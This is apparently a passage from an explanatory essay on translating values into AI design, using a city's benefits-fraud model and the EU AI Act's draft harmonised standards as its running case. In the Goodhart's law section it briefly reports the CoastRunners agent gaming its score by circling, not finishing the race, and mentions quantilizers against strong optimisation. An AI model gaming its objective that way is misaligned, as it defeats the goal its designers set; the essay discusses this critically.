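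### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something measurable that engineers use in place of what they care about. The city wants everyone to receive the right amount of money, but its model learns from the overpayments that inspectors have recorded. These records leave out a woman who receives €80 a month too little, so making the model better at predicting overpayments will not lead the city to help her.

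The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related problem in monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the familiar version of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an AI agent trained to maximise its score drove in circles and scored highly without ever finishing the race.

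David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists. They could affect the city as follows:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting the highest scores also selects the largest errors | Many top-scoring applicants are people whose risk the model overestimates |
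| Extremal | A pattern that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones | Several addresses on file often go with mistakes, but the people with the most addresses may be homeless people whom the city moved between shelters |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change what it stood for | A confusing form causes both incomplete files and overpayments, so demanding complete files leaves the confusion in place |
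| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | Inspectors whose managers count overpayments start recording €5 mistakes |

The damage a proxy does depends partly on how hard the system optimises it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the true goal plus an error. Selecting for higher proxy values still achieves more of the goal if very large successes are more common than very large errors, but otherwise further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. Suppose a system scores applicants for likely overpayment, and clerks occasionally type an extra zero into an applicant's income. The top fifth of scores might still contain many real overpayments, while the top thousandth might contain mostly typing errors.

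*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* concludes from several studies that the gap between proxy and goal widens as optimisation gets stronger, whatever the optimiser intends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that not every proxy becomes harmful, because this depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Both claims can be true, since the gap also widens when the true goal improves more slowly than the proxy. The benefits model can only choose among real applications, so it has much less room than a game-playing agent to find absurd solutions. More of the optimisation pressure probably comes from people around the model, such as a supplier whose contract rewards a particular figure.

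Measures of rights have the same weakness. If the city measures privacy by the number of data fields the model uses, the supplier can combine rent, household size and previous addresses into one "housing index". The count falls from three to one, but the model still receives just as much information about the applicant.

The city can check some proxies by investigating a random sample each year for both underpayments and overpayments. This works for money because an inspector can usually calculate the correct payment. Dignity cannot be calculated this way, so the city can only compare one imperfect measure, such as complaints, with another.

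### Weighted sums and Pareto-optimal designs

Suppose the measurements are reliable and the supplier offers three designs, each scored out of 100 for fraud detection and for privacy. The fraud-focused design scores 70 for fraud detection and 40 for privacy, the balanced design scores 52 for both, and the privacy-focused design scores 40 for fraud detection and 70 for privacy.

All three designs are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other available design does at least as well on both counts and better on one. The usual way to choose among them is to score each with a weighted sum, *w* × fraud detection + (1 − *w*) × privacy, where *w* is the weight on fraud detection.

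| Weight on fraud detection | Fraud-focused | Balanced | Privacy-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46 | 52 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 52 | 52 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 52 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 58 | 52 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 52 | 46 |

The balanced design never has the highest total, because at every possible weight at least one of the other designs scores more than 52. The fraud-focused design totals 40 + 30*w*, which is more than 52 when *w* is above 0.4, and the privacy-focused design totals 70 − 30*w*, which is more than 52 when *w* is below 0.6. An engineer who tried a thousand weights could therefore conclude that no sensible compromise exists, although the supplier has already built one. If the supplier improved the balanced design to (56, 56), it would have the highest total, but only for weights between about 0.47 and 0.53.

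A city that wants everyone to have decent privacy has a good reason to choose the balanced design, and no choice of weights can express that reason. If the city used the fraud-focused design for half of its applications and the privacy-focused design for the other half, it would average 55 on both counts, which beats the balanced design's 52. This supports the weighted sum if only the average matters, as it may for a quantity such as money. But half of the applicants would get a privacy score of 40, and the better protection of the other half would not help them. The city could select the balanced design by picking the one whose lower score is highest. Multiplying the two scores would not select it, since it gets 2,704 and the other two get 2,800.

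*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives examples of both weighted sums and Pareto-optimal sets. The planning software in a driverless car typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risk. In a study of liver transplants, Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded deaths, regional differences and transport distances. They identified the policies that another policy beat on every measure and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

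Removing designs that score worse than another on every value requires no weights, so a city should always do it. But many designs can remain, including absurd ones. A model that scored 71 on privacy and found no fraud would also be Pareto-optimal, because none of the three designs has a higher privacy score.

### Values without a common scale

A weighted sum assumes that a certain gain in fraud detection exactly makes up for the loss of one point of privacy. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that values such as liberty, equality and mercy share a common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies his view to AI and concludes that there are no correct weights for engineers to discover.

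The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. He thought such options could not be compared, but the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that they may be. She calls them "on a par", meaning that they are about equally important but very different in kind. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes her as writing that "it may matter very much which you choose", even though neither option is better.

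A small improvement to one option can test whether two options are equal or incommensurable. Suppose a city official cannot say which of two designs is better, a fraud-focused one that scores 70 on fraud detection and 40 on privacy, or a privacy-focused one that scores 40 and 70. The supplier then raises the first design's fraud score to 71. If the original designs were equally good, the improved one must now be better than the privacy-focused one. If the official still cannot choose, the original designs were not equal. A weighted sum cannot represent her view. With equal weights, both designs initially score 55, and the improvement raises the first to 55.5, so the computer ranks it higher even though the official cannot.

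Wang therefore argues that systems built as optimisers cannot identify a hard choice, even if every expert agrees that it is hard. He suggests giving a system several sets of acceptable weights and letting it decide only when they all lead to the same choice. If the acceptable weights on fraud detection were 0.45 and 0.55, the first would favour the privacy-focused design and the second the fraud-focused one, so the system would report a hard choice. An improvement from 70 to 71 would not change this result, but at 77 both sets would favour the fraud-focused design.

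This is a sensible warning mechanism, though Wang presents it as a concept and has not tested it. Somebody must still decide which weights are acceptable, and neither set would ever lead to the balanced design. Wang also notes that the method is likely to be slower and more expensive. This is a small drawback when a city chooses a design once, but a large one when a car chooses a path many times a second.

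Some philosophers reply that hard choices are hard only because people lack information, and that one option really is better. Wang disagrees, but even if these philosophers are right, the city doesn't have the missing information when it signs the contract. The city's eventual choice would reveal weights it already had only if the council had preferred the design all along, rather than picking it arbitrarily or forming a preference while discussing it. Alexy's grades of importance help little in a case this close.

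### Votes that go in circles

Even if each person could rank the options, a city would still have to combine the rankings. Suppose three groups of equal size advise the city on whether to prioritise privacy (reading little data), security (protecting public money from fraud) or welfare (paying people quickly).

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy campaigners | Privacy | Security | Welfare |
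| Taxpayers' association | Security | Welfare | Privacy |
| Benefit recipients | Welfare | Privacy | Security |

Two out of three groups prefer privacy to security, two prefer security to welfare, and two prefer welfare to privacy. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, so the chair could obtain any result by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between privacy and security, privacy wins and then loses to welfare. If it is between security and welfare, security wins and then loses to privacy.

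In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids all such trouble. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, restate his conditions, which are roughly these:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking covers every pair of options and never goes in a circle.
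- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.

With three or more options and a finite number of voters, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. A dictator in Arrow's sense is a person whose every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

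The usual response is to give up the independence condition. Many voting methods then become available, but they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. With their options renamed to match the city's, the ballots are:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Privacy | Security | Welfare |
| 4 | Privacy | Welfare | Security |
| 9 | Security | Welfare | Privacy |
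| 4 | Welfare | Privacy | Security |
| 2 | Welfare | Security | Privacy |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so welfare wins with 25 points against 24 for security and 20 for privacy. Instant runoff removes welfare because it has the fewest first places, and privacy then beats security by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the circle, privacy over security, and puts security first. The same ballots produce three different winners, so the city would have to justify its method as well as the result.

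Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting can still give a consistent result. For instance, the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles disappear if all voters see the options along the same line and like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose 40 residents want the fraud-focused design, 40 want the privacy-focused one and 20 want the balanced one, and the first two groups rank the balanced design second. The balanced design then beats each of the others by 60 to 40, although no weighted sum would have selected it.

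### Gabriel's fair principles and the case for social choice

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into a technical part and a normative part, which is choosing the values to encode. He doubts that engineers can solve the technical part first and add any values they like later, because the methods they use fit some moral theories better than others. He also finds problems with each of several possible targets for an AI system, including its user's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. Preferences, for example, may be malicious or adapted to hardship. An applicant who expects the city to treat her badly may never ask for an explanation, and a system that learned from her behaviour would act as if she did not want one.

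Gabriel prefers principles that people can accept as fair despite their moral disagreements, and calls the problem "political not metaphysical". He explores three ways to find them:

- Human rights may already have an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. But rights against harm rule out few actions, while rights to goods such as housing give more guidance and have less global support.
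- People could imagine choosing principles behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be a wrongly investigated applicant would probably demand more protection than the city's treasurer would.
- People could vote on principles and discuss them. Gabriel considers this more promising than having an AI system continuously add up everybody's preferences, which would run into impossibility theorems like Arrow's.

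Conitzer and colleagues are more optimistic about social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into collective decisions. Their strongest argument is that AI developers already combine views without acknowledging it. When developers train a language model, they have many people compare its answers, then usually fit one scoring function to all their judgements, as if everyone shared the same standard. The city does something similar when it trains a model on the records of forty inspectors, because those who closed the most files have the most influence. The city cannot get a perfect rule from social choice theory, but it can use the theory to see how its present rule combines the inspectors' judgements. The researchers expect that choosing a rule deliberately would be fairer, give more accurate answers to factual questions, and win more support.

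*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a later survey, strengthens this argument by reporting conditions under which existing training methods provably violate desirable properties of a voting rule. But Gabriel's reservation still applies, because a good voting rule cannot determine who gets a vote or filter out malicious votes.

### Values that change after deployment

Even if a city solves all of these problems when it buys the model, its values may change within a few years. Van de Poel (2018) points out in *Design for value change* that the literature on value sensitive design had paid little attention to such changes. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues give the example of sustainability, which was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technology. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*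 describes how truth and harm prevention became new values for social media platforms after the rise of fake news.

Van de Poel proposes technical features for dealing with such changes, and his article's keywords include adaptability, flexibility and robustness. For the benefits model, adaptability could mean that engineers can replace one part, such as the list of permitted data, without rebuilding the rest. Flexibility could mean that the benefits office can raise the cut-off on its own. Robustness could mean that the model uses so little data from the start that it would remain acceptable if the public became more concerned about privacy.

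Each feature has a drawback. A model that uses little data may find fewer overpayments, and a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment under the Act. If staff can easily adapt a system, they can also easily make it worse. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) recommends monitoring AI systems and updating them as values evolve, and also asks whose values should count, those of the majority, vulnerable groups or policymakers. If a newspaper exposed a large fraud, most residents might want harsher checks on everyone who receives benefits. An update that followed the majority would harm innocent applicants, which is one reason to protect some rights from updates.

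### The dispute over "European values"

The founding values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union may not give a city a fixed target that it can adopt without negotiation. Weymans, in *The virtues of plurality and abstraction*, shows that their political role is fairly recent. After the Second World War, the politicians who invoked European values were mainly conservative and gave them a Christian and anti-communist meaning. From the 1970s, European institutions sought public support by appealing to a European identity and later to a "social Europe". Neither suited a growing and diverse union, and from the 1990s an abstract list of values gradually replaced them.

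Critics call the list vague. Weymans cites Martijn Mos, who argues that the EU does not define its core principles and that the religious right exploits this. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc argues that the EU's unclear priorities for AI also allow American technology companies to present their services as perfectly aligned with European values.

Others call "European values" exclusionary. Weymans recalls that the French president Jacques Chirac described Turkish traditions as incompatible with these values, and that European governments often failed to apply them to refugees. LSE's *What is the point of AI made in Europe* (2024) associates the phrase with "a sense of moral superiority" and asks whether European AI should also benefit people elsewhere. This objection matters for a benefits model because many applicants may not have an EU passport. The Charter is less open to this objection than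 the phrase is, since it grants everyone rights such as dignity and data protection.

Weymans defends the abstractness of such values. He argues that opponents in a democracy can all appeal to liberty or equality because nobody has the final say on what these mean, and that the resulting debate unites them. This is a good argument about parliaments, but whoever writes a specification has to settle on a definition, at least for a time.

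A more legal view gained strong support on 21 April 2026. In *Values of the European Union* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Hungary had breached EU law by restricting minors' access to content portraying homosexuality or gender reassignment. The Court found a separate breach of Article 2, for the first time in a case against a member state, in addition to breaches of the Charter and other rules.

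In SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*, Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge at the Court, welcomes the judgment, which means that the values bind every member state and that their requirements cannot vary between countries. But only "manifest and particularly serious breaches" of the values violate Article 2. Rossi explains that a single case of discrimination may therefore violate the Charter without violating Article 2. She also doubts that individuals could rely on Article 2 by itself, partly because some of its values, such as freedom, lack precision. Martín Rodríguez (2026) is more critical in *La historia interminable de los valores europeos*. He considers the constitutional shape of the values unfinished and sees a tension between the Court's dominant role and Europe's plural constitutional order.

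The judgment weakens the criticism that European values are only rhetoric. But it does not make them a design target, because a benefits model could be seriously unfair without coming close to breaching Article 2. A supplier that wants to know the legal minimum should start with the Charter and the more detailed laws.

### Rights as constraints, thresholds and priorities

Instead of looking for the right weights, a designer can use a rule that does not trade every value against every other. Applied to the three designs, some common rules give these results:

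| Rule | Choice | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require at least 50 for privacy, then maximise fraud detection | Balanced | With a minimum of 53, the choice jumps to the privacy-focused design and fraud detection falls from 52 to 40 |
| Require at least 50 for both | Balanced | With a minimum of 53, no design passes |
| Put privacy first and use fraud detection only to break ties | Privacy-focused | A design with 71 for privacy and 0 for fraud detection would win |

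The first rule treats a right as a constraint instead of a goal, as Umbrello and van de Poel recommend for values that a design must respect. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however valuable. This fits how most people think about rights, since a city may not humiliate one applicant to save money for a thousand others. Gabriel warns that constraints may be hard to guarantee in systems that learn by optimising. The most promising technique he found requires designers to specify the constraints completely in advance, and it satisfies them only approximately. This is less of a problem for the city, because engineers can test finished models and reject those that fail.

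Fixed constraints are harder to apply to risk. Every method of selecting applications will sometimes send inspectors to an innocent person, so a rule that this must never happen would end all investigations. The city has to allow some risk, and to decide how much, it must do the weighing that the constraint was supposed to avoid. Since most Charter rights are not absolute, a reasonable compromise is to make the essence of each right a fixed constraint and to set the other limits openly, with reasons, after a proportionality test.

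The second rule resembles satisficing, or aiming for enough of each good instead of the maximum. Gabriel notes that satisficing may also reduce the dangers of strong optimisation. He cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's idea of "quantilizers", systems that choose at random among their best options. The city could pick 100 applications at random from the 500 with the highest scores. If the very highest scores were mostly typing errors, random selection would limit the damage, but if the scores were accurate, inspectors would find fewer overpayments. Applicants would also learn that chance had played a part in their selection.

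A strict order of priority avoids exchange rates between values, but it lets a tiny gain in the first value outweigh any loss in the second. Grouping scores into broad grades would reduce this problem. If the city counted all privacy scores from 50 to 75 as "good", it could use fraud detection to choose among the designs in that range, although the boundary at 50 would again matter a great deal.

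*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that stakeholders discuss such choices during development instead of leaving them to a formula. People sometimes form new preferences through discussion, and they can record their reasons. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that agreement on principles for AI has real value only if it comes from a deep and inclusive discussion. Such discussion takes time and may end without agreement, so the city still needs a way to make the choice once discussion ends.

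The city can also decline to automate. Gabriel stresses that the development of a particular form of AI is not inevitable. The trade-offs would remain, however, because caseworkers also weigh public money against applicants' interests, often without stating how, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own. It is often better to automate only part of the work. Software could check the arithmetic in an application and remind people about missing documents, while caseworkers decided whom to investigate. Wang warns that handing hard choices back to people would defeat the purpose of a driverless car, which must react at once, but a benefits office can usually wait a day for a caseworker to read the file.

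## What do the standards written for the Act specify?

A standards committee could make some of these choices once, for every supplier in Europe. Articles 9 to 15 of the draft Act sound technical but left the committee a great deal to decide. In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, a note written before legislators settled the final text, Michael Veale of University College London identifies decisions that would depend on values.

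### Value choices in the essential requirements

Article 9 covers risk management. The draft Act allowed a system onto the market only if the risk remaining after safeguards "is judged acceptable". It did not specify who decides this, which in practice left the decision to the provider. The provider must first decide which risks to look for. Veale points out that the Commission's list of affected rights is very wide, and that the draft did not settle whether risks to groups and communities count as well as risks to individuals. A standard might or might not require providers to talk to the people affected. It might also leave out harms that no single decision causes, such as a "target culture" in which staff change their work to suit the system. In the city, caseworkers might start entering data in whatever way keeps an applicant's score low.

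When the legislators adopted the Act in 2024, they changed Article 9 mostly in the provider's favour:

- It now concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the city withholds rent money during an investigation, the supplier can argue that the delay is not its problem.
- The provider must reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, whereas the draft required it to do so "as far as possible".
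- The article no longer tells the provider to inform the user of the remaining risks, although the instructions for use must still describe foreseeable circumstances that could lead to harm.

Parliament had wanted the judgement of acceptability to be a reasonable one, but the final text does not include that word.

Article 10 of the draft required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Many commentators attacked the demand for error-free data, though a recital had always tied it to the system's purpose. The Act now requires data to be sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for that purpose. Veale is more concerned about a less-noticed requirement that providers state their assumptions about what the data measure. He notes that a record of past crimes includes only those that were observed. Likewise, the city's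 record of overpayments includes only those that inspectors looked for and found. Someone has to decide how much evidence the supplier needs before it may treat recorded overpayments as equivalent to actual ones.

He considers the duty to examine data for bias the most visible value choice in the law, but not the core of the problem. The Act made this duty more specific by naming biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and by requiring measures to prevent and mitigate them. This brings the duty closer to discrimination law, which has no fixed threshold that a provider could copy.

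Article 12 requires logs that make a system traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose". The city could keep a short log with the date, the model version and the score, or a long one that adds every input and the inspector's reasons. An applicant who contests her investigation needs the long log, but the short one protects her privacy better. Veale worries that the article could justify very large collections of data, since nobody can monitor a right such as good administration without recording how the administration behaves. The Act lists purposes that the logs must serve and requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the logs contain the scores, this minimum would normally rule out the 90-day deletion rule that the designer derived from privacy in the value hierarchy.

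Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Veale expected the word "accuracy" to disappear during negotiations because it is the name of one particular measure, but it is still there. The example below shows why this matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications contain an overpayment:

| | Model that flags nobody | Model that flags 250 people |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
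| Innocent people flagged | 0 of 900 | 155 of 900 |
| Accuracy (share of all applications classified correctly) | 90% | 84% |

The useless model is more accurate. A supplier that reports a different measure is also deciding how many innocent people the city may investigate to find one more overpayment. The draft required the provider to declare the system's accuracy. Veale asks whether any figure would be too low to be legal, and whether a laboratory test is enough or the system needs a trial in real conditions. He predicted that standards in this area would be weak because the methods were immature, and that they would stay weak.

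### The first harmonised standard

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to turn these articles into specifications. Its request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Neither the first request, from May 2023, nor its June 2025 replacement led to a finished standard by its deadline.

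In October 2025 the two bodies adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If the national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, when they and the public can comment, the bodies can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. A charity that objects to how a draft treats a right could therefore see the standard published unchanged and have to wait for the revision. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman called for more transparency in this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

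One standard, EN 18286, is finished. It describes a quality management system, which is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to make sure it complies. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The European Parliament reported later in October that the remaining standards were still in development. The main ones are below, with "prEN" marking a draft European standard.

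| Standard | Subject | Article | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
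| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development |

EN 18286 changes rather little for a benefit applicant, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, insofar as a standard covers them, whereas EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17, which regulates the provider's organisation. A provider can use the standard to show that it is well organised, but must show separately that its data are relevant and its remaining risks acceptable.

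CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for comment, defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and notes that the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes what customers expect. For each essential requirement, the provider chooses a harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, some other standard or its own solution. It must justify either of the last two choices with objective evidence. It must also assign a specific role to approve the safeguards. An auditor could check all of this in the provider's files without finding out whether the model discriminates.

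Until the other standards are ready, suppliers can use international ones. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) breaks the legal requirements into verification tasks and matches its risk analysis with standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems. These standards are useful, but following them gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. The European Commission also considers the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 inconsistent with the quality management that the Act requires, so it requested a new standard.

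### How the risk management draft works

Of the drafts, prEN 18228 on risk management is the closest to the question of values. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished a version in December and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November 2026 as the deadline for public comments in Germany. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite prEN 18228 in early July 2027, five months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to benefits systems.

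CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft itself, builds on established methods for managing product safety. For the benefits model, its process would run roughly as follows:

1. The supplier's management adopts a policy for setting risk acceptability criteria, the rules by which a provider decides that the risk remaining after safeguards may be accepted. The supplier then sets criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk. One criterion might be that the model flags no more than 10% of innocent people in any group.
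2. The supplier describes the model's purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could cause harm. It identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the situations in which people encounter them. A hazard might be training data from neighbourhoods that inspectors searched unusually hard.
3. It estimates how probable and how severe each harm is, and evaluates the result against its criteria.
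4. It tests the system, if necessary in real conditions, following a written plan.
5. It introduces safeguards in order of priority. Under Article 9, it first tries to remove the risk through design, for example by dropping a data field. It then adds controls, such as a second check of flagged applications, and finally provides information and training.
6. It judges the remaining risks one by one, and then all of them together.
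7. It reviews the process and keeps the records in a file. After the sale, it collects information about the system's use and acts on what it learns.

The draft requires these criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two suppliers can therefore follow the same seven steps and reach opposite conclusions. The earlier model wrongly flagged 20% of innocent people in one group and 5% in the other. A supplier with a limit of 10% would have to redesign it, while a supplier with a limit of 25% could sell it. Each would need evidence for its limit. The second might point out that caseworkers flagged 24% of innocent applicants before the city bought any software. That would show that the model is an improvement, but not that 20% is acceptable.

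This approach comes, in nearly the same words, from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, where it works fairly well. A heart valve manufacturer can compare the deaths its product may cause with the deaths it prevents, and the patient who bears the risk also hopes to benefit. With the benefits model, however, the applicant bears the risk while the city saves money.

### Fundamental rights in the risk management draft

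Including fundamental rights creates new difficulties for the bodies that assess products, according to an analysis by the Commission's research centre cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Orwat and colleagues likewise attribute the main problems of regulating AI by risk to the kind of risk involved.

The draft's definitions show one reason for the difficulty. The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm as damage to health or an interference with a fundamental right. According to the definition as reproduced by iTeh Standards, an interference "does not require any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". For example, someone who reads a person's private data without her consent interferes with her privacy even if she never finds out.

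This is good law, but it fits awkwardly with measuring risk as a combination of probability and severity. Toys rarely choke children, and a manufacturer can lower the risk by making such accidents rarer. The benefits model interferes with privacy every time it works as intended, because it processes an applicant's tax and housing records. The probability is therefore 100%, and the assessment depends entirely on severity. Since most rights allow justified interferences, the supplier must also work out which of these certain "harms" are lawful, so judging whether the risk is acceptable again requires the proportionality test.

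Severity has no scale either, and the draft notes that the term does not imply a number. The October 2025 draft on quality management quoted an earlier version of the definition with a longer note, which told providers to consider the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible, and whether those people include children or others at particular risk. The May 2026 risk draft omits this list from its definition. That is a loss, because the list would have directed the supplier to questions it can answer, such as how quickly the city could repay an applicant who missed her rent.

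The draft does provide some useful distinctions for rights:

| Term in the draft | Meaning | Consequence for the benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute right | Nobody may limit it in any circumstances | The supplier cannot set an acceptable level of degrading treatment |
| Qualified right | The law permits interference under certain conditions | Privacy needs a criterion that reflects those conditions |
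| Privately enforceable right | Private companies have a greater legal responsibility to protect it | Discrimination law may bind the supplier as well as the city |
| Vulnerable group | People whose circumstances or characteristics expose them to more risk | Nearly all applicants may qualify, since they depend on the decision for their livelihood |

The category of privately enforceable rights could mislead a supplier into neglecting the rights that bind only public authorities, although its customer is one.

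Annex C of the draft covers fundamental rights in more detail. One part deals with how their protection varies, and another with setting acceptability criteria for interferences. The supplier most needs the second part, but the annex is "informative", which in standards means that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. A supplier could disregard it and still conform to the standard, as long as it followed the binding clauses on criteria. Another informative annex covers the objective evidence for those criteria.

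The draft also defines an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The supplier is supposed to find out what those values are. It could do so through consultation, which a note recommends for setting criteria and evaluating risks. Another note says that the perceptions of affected people can inform the assessment of an interference but do not determine the result. This is sensible when a majority is comfortable with discrimination, but it could also let a supplier dismiss applicants' feelings of humiliation because it does not understand them.

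In a forum for standards experts, Anita Prinzie wrote in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems* that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking. She gave the example of a system that wrongly rejects a student from an education programme. She argued that a system's benefits typically cannot make up for infringing a right, and asked for suggestions. The one reply recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and involving the people affected. This is reasonable advice, but it isn't a method for defining acceptable risks. Her argument goes a little too far for qualified rights, because courts let a public interest justify some interferences. But it shows why a supplier can't simply subtract harms from benefits, as it might for a heart valve.

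### Data, bias and accuracy

The drafts on data, bias and accuracy have to cover both a system that reads X-rays and one that scores benefit applicants, so a single required figure would make little sense. The Commission's 2023 request allowed for this by defining accuracy broadly, as a system's ability to perform its task, and by asking for metrics suited to particular kinds of system where justified. This avoids equating accuracy with the share of correct predictions, on which a model that flags nobody can score best when few people should be flagged, but the supplier still has to choose a measure.

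The committee has linked the drafts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the data draft refers to the bias draft "normatively", so a provider must apply the relevant parts of the bias standard to conform to the data standard. Separate documents add detail on logging and on evaluating computer vision. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* dates the enquiry on the main logging draft to 28 May 2026. The risk management draft refers to an edition of the main logging draft that also covers human oversight.

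Standards of this kind can fix the procedure and the vocabulary, and they can require a provider to measure and report certain things. For the benefits model, other decisions would remain:

| Subject | What a standard for every sector can fix | What the supplier must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which properties of the data to check and document | Whether past investigations represent next year's applicants well enough |
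| Bias | How to calculate a measure and report it | Which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept |
| Accuracy | How to run a test and declare the result | How many missed overpayments are as bad as one needless investigation |
| Logging | Which events to record and in what form | How much to record about each applicant and inspector |

The middle column is useful. Amsterdam's developers examined some groups but overlooked others, such as full-time parents, and a required list of comparisons might have revealed the omission before journalists did. A city could also compare suppliers' offers if they all calculated the false positive rate in the same way. But to fix the last column, a standards committee would have to weigh money against people's privacy and peace of mind for 27 countries.

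### Whether a standard should set the limits

According to a recital in the Council of the EU's text of the Omnibus (2026), standards "should provide technical solutions for providers". The risk management draft instead gives providers a procedure for finding their own solutions. Critics can argue that this leaves the most important value choice with the company that profits from the sale. Veale argues that a standards body makes a very value-laden decision if it fixes the level of confidence below which a system must warn its user that an output is uncertain, but has not really produced a standard if it leaves that level to providers.

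The presumption of conformity makes this criticism more serious. According to the European Commission, it shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that a product does not comply. The city's supplier could choose a lenient criterion, document it carefully and assess its own compliance, and the authority would then have to prove it wrong. The Act limits this danger by letting an authority demand changes even to a compliant system if it finds that the system puts fundamental rights at risk. But the authority must first notice the problem, and a lenient criterion is unlikely to attract attention if it is well documented.

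There is also a reasonable argument for leaving the limits out. Engineers on a technical committee have no mandate to decide how many innocent people a city may investigate, and any number they chose would soon look like permission to investigate that many. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes how the legislators and the Commission assessed risk in the abstract when they defined the Act's risk levels, and partly left the concrete assessment to providers and deployers. On this view, the people who know the system and its setting are best placed to judge, guided by the law.

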